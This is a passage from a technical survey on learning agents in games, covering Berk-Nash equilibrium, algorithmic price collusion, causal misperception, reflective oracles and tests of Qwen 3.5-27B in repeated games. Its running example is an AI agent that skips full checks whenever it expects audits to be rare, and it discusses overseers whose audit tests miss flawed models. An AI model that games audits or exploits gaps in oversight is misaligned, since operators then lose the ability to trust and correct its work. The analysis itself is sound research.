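An agent can correct a mistaken belief only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Suppose company rules fix the audit rate at 30%, so the shortcut is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 to the agent. The agent sees every audit but considers only two possible rates, 10% and 60%. Neither rate fits the logs well, but 10% fits slightly better, so after a few hundred jobs the agent is almost certain of it. It then values the shortcut at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and takes it every time, losing 0.2 per job on average.

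This is not a self-confirming equilibrium, because the agent sees three times as many audits as it expects. The agent keeps its mistaken belief because it has no better hypothesis to switch to.

### The best fit among wrong models

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for agents like this one. Each player has a subjective model, which here is a set of probability distributions over what the player might observe after each action. The model is misspecified if, roughly, the set leaves out the true distribution. Esponda and Pouzo measure how far a distribution $Q_\theta$ in the set is from the true distribution $Q$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

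$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_{o}Q(o)\ln\frac{Q(o)}{Q_\theta(o)}$$

This divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly one observation o favours the truth over the model on average. It is zero if the model is exactly right and infinite if the model rules out something that happens. In the audit example, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 for the 10% hypothesis and about 0.184 for the 60% one. The difference is about 0.03 per job, so after 200 jobs the evidence typically favours the 10% hypothesis by a factor of about e⁶, or 400 to 1. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) notes that Berk (1966) and White (1982) established that estimates from a misspecified model converge to a value that fits best in this sense.

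A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies for which each agent has a belief that meets two conditions. The agent's policy is a best response to the belief, and the belief gives positive probability only to the models that minimise

$$K_i(\pi,\theta)=\sum_{s_i,a_i}p(s_i)\,\pi^i(a_i\mid s_i)\;D\big(Q_\pi(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\,\big\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's private signal and $a_i$ is its action. The agent's own policy $\pi^i$ appears as a weight, so a model has to fit well only for the actions the agent often takes. The other agents' policies enter through $Q_\pi$, the true distribution of observations. The best-fitting model may therefore change when any agent changes its policy.

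One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows how an agent's actions can strengthen its mistake. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then sees him perform again. Both performances are pure luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the instructor thinks the second equals the first plus the effect of her feedback and some noise. Suppose she criticises below-average performances and praises above-average ones. Below-average performances average −0.8, so students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism, and they get worse by 0.8 on average after praise. She concludes that criticism works better than praise by 1.6.

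Suppose that dishonest feedback lowers her payoff by twice the distance from average of the performance she misrepresents. She then criticises anything up to 0.8 above average. This changes her data, because she now praises only very good performances, which are followed by larger declines. The estimated advantage of criticism rises to about 1.74, so she criticises even more. She stops adjusting when she criticises everything less than 0.88 above average, which is 81% of performances. At that point her policy is a best response to her best-fitting model, even though her feedback has no effect on anyone.

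Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which each player's set of models includes the true one. If the data also identify a single distribution of outcomes, even for actions the player never takes, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it is a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players update by Bayes' rule and their behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will converge.

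### Two sellers who ignore each other

When several agents have misspecified models, each may mistake the others' behaviour for a feature of its environment. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + q units when its own price is p and its rival's is q. Neither seller's model includes the rival's price. Each experiments with small price changes, fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, and sets the price that maximises revenue according to that line.

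If their experiments are independent, the rival's price changes look like random noise. Each seller correctly infers that it loses 2 units for every 1 it adds to its price. If the rival's average price is q̄, the fitted line is 12 + q̄ − 2p and the best price is (12 + q̄)/4, which is 4.5 when q̄ is 6. If both sellers keep adjusting this way, they reach the Nash price of 4 without knowing that they are in a game, and each earns 32.

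The result is different if both sellers run the same algorithm and always test the same price at the same time. Then q equals p in every observation, and sales are 12 − 2p + p = 12 − p. Each seller infers that it loses only 1 unit for every 1 it adds to its price, so it charges 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. A price of 6 is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint revenue. But it is not a best response, because a seller that charged 4.5 while its rival charged 6 would sell 9 units and earn 40.5.

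This is a case of confounding because the shared schedule of experiments moves both prices, and the rival's price also affects sales. The sellers' data show that sales are 7.5 and revenue is 33.75 when both prices are 4.5, but not what happens under the intervention do(p = 4.5), which leaves the rival's price at 6. More data of the same kind will not help, because the line 12 − p predicts sales correctly in every joint experiment.

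When the sellers' price experiments are partly correlated, prices are intermediate. Let ρ be the average change in the rival's price when a seller's own experimental price rises by 1. Each seller then estimates a demand slope of −(2 − ρ), and both settle at a price of 12/(3 − ρ).

| ρ | Demand each seller infers | Price | Revenue each | Revenue from a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 − 2p | 4 | 32 | 32 |
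| 0.5 | 14.4 − 1.5p | 4.8 | 34.56 | 35.28 |
| 1 | 12 − p | 6 | 36 | 40.5 |

If sellers never experiment, almost any price can last. Suppose both sellers always charge 3 and each sells 9 units. Each then has only one data point for estimating demand. The line 18 − 3p passes through that point and makes 3 the best price. For the same reason, every common price between 0 and 12 is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt found in 2015 that the outcome also depends on which part of the line sellers have to estimate. According to a summary in an online appendix by Hansen and colleagues, prices converge to the Nash level if sellers know the slope for their own price and to the monopoly level if they know only the intercept. If they know neither, the outcome depends on the starting prices.

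### Where the correlation comes from

The example assumes a value for the correlation ρ, but the sellers' own algorithms produce that correlation. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose algorithms could choose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. For each price, the algorithm added a bonus to the average past profit if it had rarely tried that price, then picked the price with the highest total. The Nash price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80. After 2 million rounds, prices were close to Nash when random noise dominated profits, and close to monopoly when there was little noise.

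With little noise, two identical algorithms respond to similar results in the same way and start testing the same prices at the same time. The sellers' final prices were within one cent of each other in 69% of runs with the least noise and 3% with the most. When Hansen and colleagues used an algorithm that sometimes picks a price at random, prices returned to the Nash equilibrium at every noise level. When they instead made one seller copy the other's price, both ended up at the monopoly price.

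*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) proves a more general version for sellers who keep experimenting in small steps and refit their model to the latest batch of data. If sellers cannot see each other's prices, each ends up acting as if its rival's price responded to its own at the rate ρ. If the experiments are independent, or if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its model, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires a seller's own price to affect its sales strongly enough compared with its rivals' prices. In the example above, this condition holds whenever 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

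Light and Wang also describe how correlation could arise in real markets without any agreement among sellers. Sellers may use the same repricing software, which updates many clients' prices on one schedule, or a marketplace may limit how often they can change prices. But correlation does not always raise prices. If small sellers track one large competitor and not each other, their remaining price changes can be negatively correlated, which can push prices below the Nash level.

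Independent experiments may not be enough if they happen only at the start. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who experiment independently for a while, then always charge the price that looks best given their whole history. Suppose the two sellers above first experiment around a price of 3. The best response to 3 is 3.75, so both raise their prices at the same time. Their histories are now correlated, so each underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price, and both raise prices further. As the initial experiments get smaller and the later phase gets longer, the final price approaches 6 if the sellers start around 3, and 5 if they start around 5.

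This differs from Light and Wang's result because these sellers stop varying their prices independently. Larger initial experiments keep prices closer to the Nash level because the later, correlated prices then make up a smaller share of the data. Baek and colleagues also simulated the process with demand estimates from the Boston rental market, and prices again ended above the Nash level for a wide range of starting conditions. The simulations do not establish that landlords' actual software behaves this way.

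The sellers also have little reason to fix their models. A seller that fixed its model alone could earn 40.5 by undercutting its rival, but if both fixed theirs, they would return to 32 each. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly prefer to remain "willfully misspecified", at their customers' expense.

### Equilibrium with a wrong causal graph

The sellers' error is a missing variable. An agent can also have all the relevant variables and connect them wrongly. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, represents such an agent by a causal graph G, which it fits to the true long-run distribution p. The agent's belief is

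$$p_G(v)=\prod_{V}p\big(v\mid pa^G_V\big)$$

where $pa^G_V$ are the values of V's parents in the agent's graph. Every factor on the right is a correct conditional probability. The product can still be wrong, because G may omit or reverse real dependencies. Of all distributions consistent with the graph, $p_G$ has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from p, so the agent is again using the best fit among wrong models. In equilibrium, its action is optimal given $p_G$, and p includes the effects of acting that way.

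Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives an example called the Dieter's Dilemma. In a simplified numerical version, half of all people are healthy, and a dietary supplement has no effect on health. A blood marker is normal if a person is healthy or takes the supplement. The true causal graph is therefore supplement → marker ← health, but the agent believes it is supplement → marker → health.

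Let α be the share of people who have taken the supplement in the past. A person with a normal marker is healthy with probability 1/(1 + α), and nobody with an abnormal marker is healthy. The supplement guarantees a normal marker, which half of those who don't take it also have. The agent therefore believes that the supplement raises the chance of being healthy by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha}=\frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$$

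Suppose health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.2. Even if almost everyone takes it, the apparent benefit is 0.25, so the agent keeps taking it, and the resulting data continue to support the belief. If the cost is 0.3, two thirds of people take the supplement in equilibrium, because the marker is a weaker predictor of health as more people take it.

The agent could discover its mistake by comparing people who take the supplement with people who don't, since half of each group is healthy. It never makes this comparison because its graph has no arrow from the supplement to health. Adding that arrow would correct its choice even if the arrow between the marker and health still pointed the wrong way, because the graph could then represent p exactly.

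Checking average forecasts would not reveal the problem either. The agent is too optimistic about people who take the supplement and too pessimistic about those who don't, and the errors cancel to give the correct average of one half. *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2016) proves that an agent's forecasts are never systematically biased if and only if its graph is perfect, meaning that any two parents of the same variable are linked. The agent's graph meets this condition because no variable in it has two parents. An overseer who tests only whether an agent's predictions are right on average could therefore approve a model that leads to bad decisions.

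### Coarse models of other players

Two older concepts, cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium, describe agents who know how others behave on average but miss how that behaviour depends on circumstances. Esponda and Pouzo show that Berk-Nash equilibrium covers analogy-based expectation equilibrium and the extreme form of cursed equilibrium, in which agents ignore this dependence entirely.

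In Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium (2005), players underestimate how much others' actions depend on their private information. A fully cursed player ignores this dependence. Suppose both types of AI system report honestly in the version of the evaluation game where the human sees only the report. A fully cursed human knows that 10% of systems report "high", but does not connect the reports to capability. She assigns probability 0.1 to high capability after either report, so she deploys every system and earns 0.4 on average. If she understood the reports, she could deploy only after "low" and earn 0.9. Honest reporting is not a Bayesian equilibrium of this game, but it is stable with a fully cursed human because the system gains nothing by lying to her.

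In Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005), players group similar situations together and learn only the average behaviour in each group. Suppose half of the agent's jobs are urgent, and the operator audits 40% of ordinary jobs and no urgent ones. An agent that groups all jobs together expects a 20% audit rate on every job, which is correct on average, so it always takes the shortcut and gets an average utility of 0.2. It would get 0.5 if it took the shortcut only on urgent jobs.

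### Causal Mirage Equilibrium

So far, each agent's model has been the best fit to real data. Tembine (2025), in *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence*, considers generative AI agents whose internal representations may drift away from reality and reinforce themselves, as when a system keeps building on its own earlier outputs. Each agent has an internal state z, and the outside world has a state x. Tembine defines the agent's mirage intensity as

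$$M=\frac{r\,c}{g+\varepsilon}$$

where r is how strongly the internal state reinforces itself, c is the agent's confidence in it, g is how well it matches the world on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small positive constant. In a Causal Mirage Equilibrium, the joint distribution of world, internal states and actions stays the same over time, each internal state reproduces itself, and M exceeds 1 by a fixed margin for every agent. Each agent also chooses its best action, but only from those that keep M above this threshold.

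Tembine's main theorem establishes that such an equilibrium exists under certain continuity and convexity conditions and other assumptions, including that every agent always has an action that keeps M above the threshold. The theorem does not explain why agents would lose touch with reality, because the definition forbids any action that would restore the connection. For example, the definition may forbid an agent from checking its beliefs against an outside source, even when the agent would do better by checking.

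The proof also wrongly infers from an unchanging distribution that each internal state stays fixed. If states A and B each have probability one half, and at every step A changes to B and B to A, the distribution stays the same while every state changes. Tembine's definition also requires local stability, which the proof treats as a separate property and does not address. The abstract announces a theorem that grounded states become unstable once reinforcement dominates, but the paper illustrates this claim with a diagram and does not prove it.

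The paper contains no measurements, and Tembine leaves estimating mirage intensity (M) in language models to future work. Anyone estimating it would first have to choose a scale for reinforcement and one for confidence. The definition allows any continuous function for each, so doubling the confidence scale doubles M and can move it above the threshold of 1 even if the system has not changed.

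## Do learning agents reach these equilibria?

An agent that considers the truth possible can correct its mistakes by updating on what it sees. When the other agents are learning too, the truth includes how they learn. In the earlier monthly cycle, the agent averaged −0.5 per job because it treated the audit rate as fixed. But the operator was following a simple rule of auditing every job in the month after one with shortcuts, and none otherwise. An agent that gave this rule some probability would soon recognise it, and could then take shortcuts every other month and average 0.5 per job.

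### From a grain of truth to Nash equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that learning of this kind leads to Nash equilibrium if the players' priors meet one condition. The players repeat the same game forever and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each player sees everyone's actions and knows its own payoffs, but it need not know the others' payoffs. The argument has four steps:

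1. Each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to what actually happens.
2. Each player updates by Bayes' rule. Its forecasts then merge with the true probabilities, so that they eventually agree closely about all future play.
3. Each player best-responds to its forecasts. Since these are almost correct on the path of play, the players are close to a subjective equilibrium.
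4. Because everyone sees all actions, the construction described earlier for subjective equilibria gives an approximate Nash equilibrium with almost the same play.

In an approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium, and so is cooperation backed by threats if the players are patient enough.

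In a working-paper version for two players, Kalai and Lehrer required each player to give positive probability to the policy that the other actually uses. That policy can itself involve learning, because an agent with a prior and a method of updating and choosing follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, even if its actions keep changing. The published version requires only that a player's beliefs not give probability zero to anything that can actually happen. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, weakened the condition further and gave the first conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

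### What a small prior weight costs

A player can learn quickly even if it starts out almost sure that the truth is false. Let P(h) be the true probability of a history h, and let w be the prior weight on the truth. The player's forecast Q is a weighted average of its hypotheses, and P is one of them, so Q(h) is at least w × P(h) for every history. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state this as a bound of 1/w on the ratio of true to forecast probability. Taking logarithms, averaging over histories and splitting the result into rounds gives

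$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[D(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\big]\ \le\ -\ln w$$

Here $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the true and forecast probabilities for round t, given the earlier rounds, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The left side is the player's total expected prediction loss over all rounds, minus that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

An agent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the truth therefore has a total expected divergence of at most 4.6 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). With a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats. In the earlier example, forecasting a 10% audit rate when the true rate is 30% adds about 0.154 nats per job, so an agent that starts with a weight of 0.01 makes forecasts this bad on at most 30 jobs on average, however long the game lasts.

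The bound does not restrict when the bad forecasts occur. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), errors about the near future shrink at the rate 1/√t, except in a vanishing share of rounds. Making these errors ten times smaller therefore takes roughly 100 times as many rounds. The bound also does not limit errors in off-path beliefs.

### Why learning and optimising can conflict

A grain of truth is easy to assume for one player but hard to arrange for all of them, because the modeller needs a list of policies that includes each player's best response to a prior over that list. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small list, originally from Kalai and Lehrer, that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on it cooperates until a planned round or until someone defects, and then defects forever. For example, if a patient player is almost sure that the other will first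 defect in round 20, its best response is to first defect in round 19, and that policy is on the list.

But this list leaves out almost all policies, including every forgiving one. Expanding it to include all policies wouldn't work, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that in many games no list can be both reasonably rich and consistent. The conflict is clearest in matching pennies, where player 1 wins if both players choose the same side of a coin and player 2 wins if they choose different sides. Randomising never raises expected utility, so player 1 always has a best response that is a pure policy. Suppose it uses one. If that policy is on the list, a reasonably rich list should also include the policy that makes the same calculation and then picks the other side. If player 2 uses this second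 policy, player 1 loses every round. But if player 1 had learned to predict player 2 and were best-responding, it would pick the same side as player 2 and win every round. So player 1 either has not learned to predict player 2 or is not best-responding.

The theorem itself allows policies that randomise. Wyeth and colleagues summarise it as four conditions that cannot all hold in games like matching pennies:

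- The players learn to predict each other.
- The list contains simple variants of its policies, such as one with the actions swapped.
- For every policy that randomises, the list contains a pure policy that uses only actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

Foster and Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly the same expected utility. With these changes, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the players never randomise. In matching pennies, a player that could predict the other's pure actions would exploit them, and the other would not be best-responding. Foster and Young concluded that the players almost never learn to predict each other or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

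Both results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they show that its condition is hard to satisfy in games where each player wants to be unpredictable.

### Reflective oracles

If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes, because each simulates the other simulating it. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way around this, an idealised device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, given some input, would produce a certain output with probability greater than p. The program being asked about may also consult the oracle, so agents can reason about agents as powerful as themselves. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the answer can be random.

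The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print "A", then prints "B" if the answer is yes and "A" if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints "A" with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that reflective oracles exist, and applied them to single-round games.

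An agent can also choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher expected utility. If they are tied, the oracle's random answer decides. In matching pennies, the oracle's answers can make each player choose heads and tails equally often, which keeps the other player's actions tied.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) applied this idea to the grain-of-truth problem. Their list contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable policies and best responses to suitable priors over the list itself. They proved that agents who do not know the game can converge to approximate best responses. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known.

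Wyeth and colleagues supply that solution by constructing a single policy on the list that acts as a prior over all the others, and they show that the best response to it is also on the list. If every player in a computable repeated game starts from this prior and best-responds, play comes close to ε-Nash equilibrium play with probability 1. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time.

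When the game is unknown, a Bayesian agent that best-responds to its beliefs may not explore enough, because it may consider experiments too dangerous, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis about its environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response then approaches 1. The agents do not need to know at the start that other agents exist.

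This construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating the third condition. The list contains a randomising policy that differs from every pure policy on the list at some point, so no pure policy can replace it. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because a game with arbitrary real numbers added to its payoffs is almost never computable. The oracle can also make the values of two actions exactly equal.

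### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer. But the program cannot compute how close its current guess is, so an agent that needs to act now has no guarantee that its approximation is good enough.

The theorems also require every player to use the same oracle. When the players' predictions of each other have several consistent solutions, the shared oracle selects one for all of them. The shared oracle resembles Harsanyi's common prior because it coordinates the players' beliefs before the game starts. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

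*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can get a similar guarantee without modeling its environment. The agent, AIQI, directly predicts the reward it will collect over a fixed number of future rounds after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random. Its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards. This requirement is again circular, because those rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on its predictions. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues face the same kind of problem.

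For any ε > 0, Kim and Lee can choose AIQI's settings so that its expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. They satisfy the grain-of-truth condition with a reflective oracle, so AIQI avoids planning but still depends on an oracle that is not computable. The guarantee covers one agent in one environment, but if several such agents shared an oracle, each would be part of the others' environments, so they should all eventually come close to best responses.

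### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Language models don't fit these theorems well, because they choose their outputs partly at random instead of maximising expected utility. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent's policy from their beliefs and best-respond to it. If the agent gives probability $p_k$ to hypothesis k and utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, drawing a single hypothesis costs it at most

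$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with a best response to its full beliefs. This is the probability that two independent draws would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18, and one that is 99% sure loses at most about 0.02. Uncertainty between hypotheses that would lead to the same payoffs does no harm, so the agent does not always have to identify the opponent's exact policy.

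Kang proves that if all players choose this way, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem also covers players who must learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations. Both versions assume that each player considers a finite menu of policies and assigns positive probability to the opponent's actual policy. They also assume that, as evidence accumulates, the player puts almost all its probability on policies that are equivalent to the true one for its own decisions, and that it carries out the plan it selects.

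The menu condition raises the original difficulty again. The opponent is also updating and sampling, so its actual policy is that whole procedure. A menu of simple policies contains that policy only if the opponent behaves exactly like one of them.

Kang also excludes a class of games in which, according to Norman (2022), learning and optimisation can conflict even on the path of play. The condition compares two numbers for each player. The first is the most the player can get by committing to a single action if the opponent chooses the best response that is worst for the player. The second is the lowest expected utility to which the opponent can hold the player when the player best-responds. A game is excluded if the first number is lower than the second for every player. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the first number is −1 and the second is 0 for both players, so the game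 is excluded.

Kang describes this as excluding games without a pure equilibrium, but the formal condition excludes fewer games. It allows the audit game, which has no pure equilibrium in a single round, because the agent gets 0 by always doing the full check, and 0 is also the lowest utility the operator can hold it to.

### Tests with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested three decision rules with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. With direct choice, the model picked an action with its usual reasoning switched off. With predict-then-act, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. With sample-then-respond, it named a policy the opponent might be following, and a surrounding program simulated several candidate policies against that policy and chose the best.

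Two copies of the model played each other in five games:

- **Battle of the sexes:** both players want to choose the same action, but they prefer different ones.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the players can cooperate or defect.
- **Promotions:** two firms choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war.
- **Samaritan:** a helper decides whether to help someone who can work or shirk.
- **Lemons:** a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

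Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang ran each rule 20 times in each game and scored rounds 190 to 200. The first measure counted any action pair that belonged to a one-round Nash equilibrium or to a specified cooperative pattern. With known payoffs, all three rules scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in Lemons. This measure is lenient because in the prisoner's dilemma it counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

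In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative pattern and told each player to expect the other to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern was to cooperate and to answer a defection with three rounds of retaliation. The score was the percentage of rounds that matched the pattern. Direct choice and predict-then-act scored 0% in all five games. Sample-then-respond scored 99.5% (one miss in 220 rounds) in the prisoner's dilemma and Samaritan, and 100% in the other three.

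The third experiment hid the payoff tables, so each player had to learn its payoffs from noisy private observations. The scores below are percentages for direct choice, predict-then-act, and sample-then-respond, in that order.

| Game | Any equilibrium | Specified cooperative pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the sexes** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
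| **Promotions** | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| **Samaritan** | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| **Lemons** | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

These results fit Kang's prediction that looking one round ahead is enough to reach some equilibrium but not to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. They are weaker evidence about the model's own strategic reasoning, because the surrounding program compared the candidate policies and none of the three rules let the model reason freely about future rounds. In the third experiment, the payoff tables that the sampling agent considered always included the true one.

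The tests are weak evidence about independently built agents, the main concern of Kang's paper. The two players were copies of one model with the same instructions, and in the second and third experiments each was told to expect the pattern that the other had also been given. So each player's beliefs about the other were close to the truth from the start. The main open question is whether this condition holds for agents from different developers. Kang's theorem allows players that are not copies, but it requires each player's menu to contain the other's policy.

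If two developers both tell their agents to take turns in the battle of the sexes, but one agent expects to start with the first action and the other with the second, the agents will choose different actions in every round. Playing more rounds will not help them coordinate if neither agent's menu contains the other's schedule. A stronger test than Kang's would pair different models whose developers had chosen the menus and prompts separately. It could also include the audit game, which has no pure equilibrium in a single round, unlike all five games Kang tested.

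## What changes when agents believe they resemble each other?

The two players in Kang's tests were copies of one model, but each chose as if the other's move were unrelated to its own. An agent that knows it faces a copy could reason differently. Suppose two copies of an AI agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues. Each cell lists the agent's utility first.

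| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. If p doesn't depend on what the agent does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But two identical deterministic programs with the same input always make the same choice, so either both agents get 2 or both get 1.

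Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so p stays fixed and the agent defects. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 2, while defecting is worth 1.

The earlier planning agents were causal, because they treated their own actions as interventions. An evidential agent conditions on its action instead. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that this requires only observational data, such as records of what similar agents saw, did and received. Relying on such data could lead the agent to repeat the mistake about urgent jobs, where shortcuts looked safe only because the operator rarely audited those jobs. It avoids that mistake if it can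 see which jobs are urgent, because it then compares actions on jobs of the same kind. It cannot control for the common cause in this way when it faces a copy, because that cause is the reasoning that produces its choice.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, which includes other agents but not itself. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues have beliefs about universes, each of which specifies the agent's own policy and everything it interacts with. An embedded agent therefore predicts both its own actions and its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. Its beliefs are coupled if it treats evidence about its own policy as evidence about the other agents' policies.

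One numerical example can be read as a prisoner's dilemma. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its probability for the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that chance is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so the agent cooperates. An agent that learned nothing from its own action would put the chance at 0.5 either way, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

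Neither player influences the other in either universe. The link comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and if it knew, it would defect in both.

Coupled beliefs make sense if agents have a common origin, such as the same base model, or have independently found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues add an argument from simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours copies. They measure the coupling between a policy π and an environment ν by

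$$\ln\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where w is the prior probability. In the example, this is ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.69 for each universe. The earlier bound on total prediction loss falls by the same amount, from 1.39 to 0.69 nats. The drawback is that the bound rises for universes where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests.

### Embedded equilibria and dependency equilibria

A subjective embedded equilibrium has the same two conditions as a subjective equilibrium, best response and confirmation. The difference is that an agent may expect the others to act differently depending on its own simultaneous action. In a single round, every action that agent i takes must maximise

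$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\rho_i(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the agent's belief about everyone's actions, including its own.

An agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what it should expect if it defects. Meulemans and colleagues define this expectation by taking a limit. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. For every positive ε, the agent is certain that if it defects, the other will too, and this remains true in the limit as ε goes to zero. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agent had given probability ε to defecting alone instead of to mutual defection, defecting would be worth 3. Both beliefs are consistent with everything the agent sees, so whether it cooperates depends on an off-path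 belief, one about what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

The embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a single distribution that is common knowledge. This distribution describes how the agents' policies are related, and all agents use it to evaluate actions they never take. If the distribution holds the other agents' policies fixed, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

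Both concepts build on dependency equilibrium, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2003 to make cooperation rational in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) defines it as a joint distribution over actions in which every action with positive probability maximises the player's expected utility, conditional on taking that action. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers ignoring a signal assumes that the others still follow theirs, so both prisoners must still defect.

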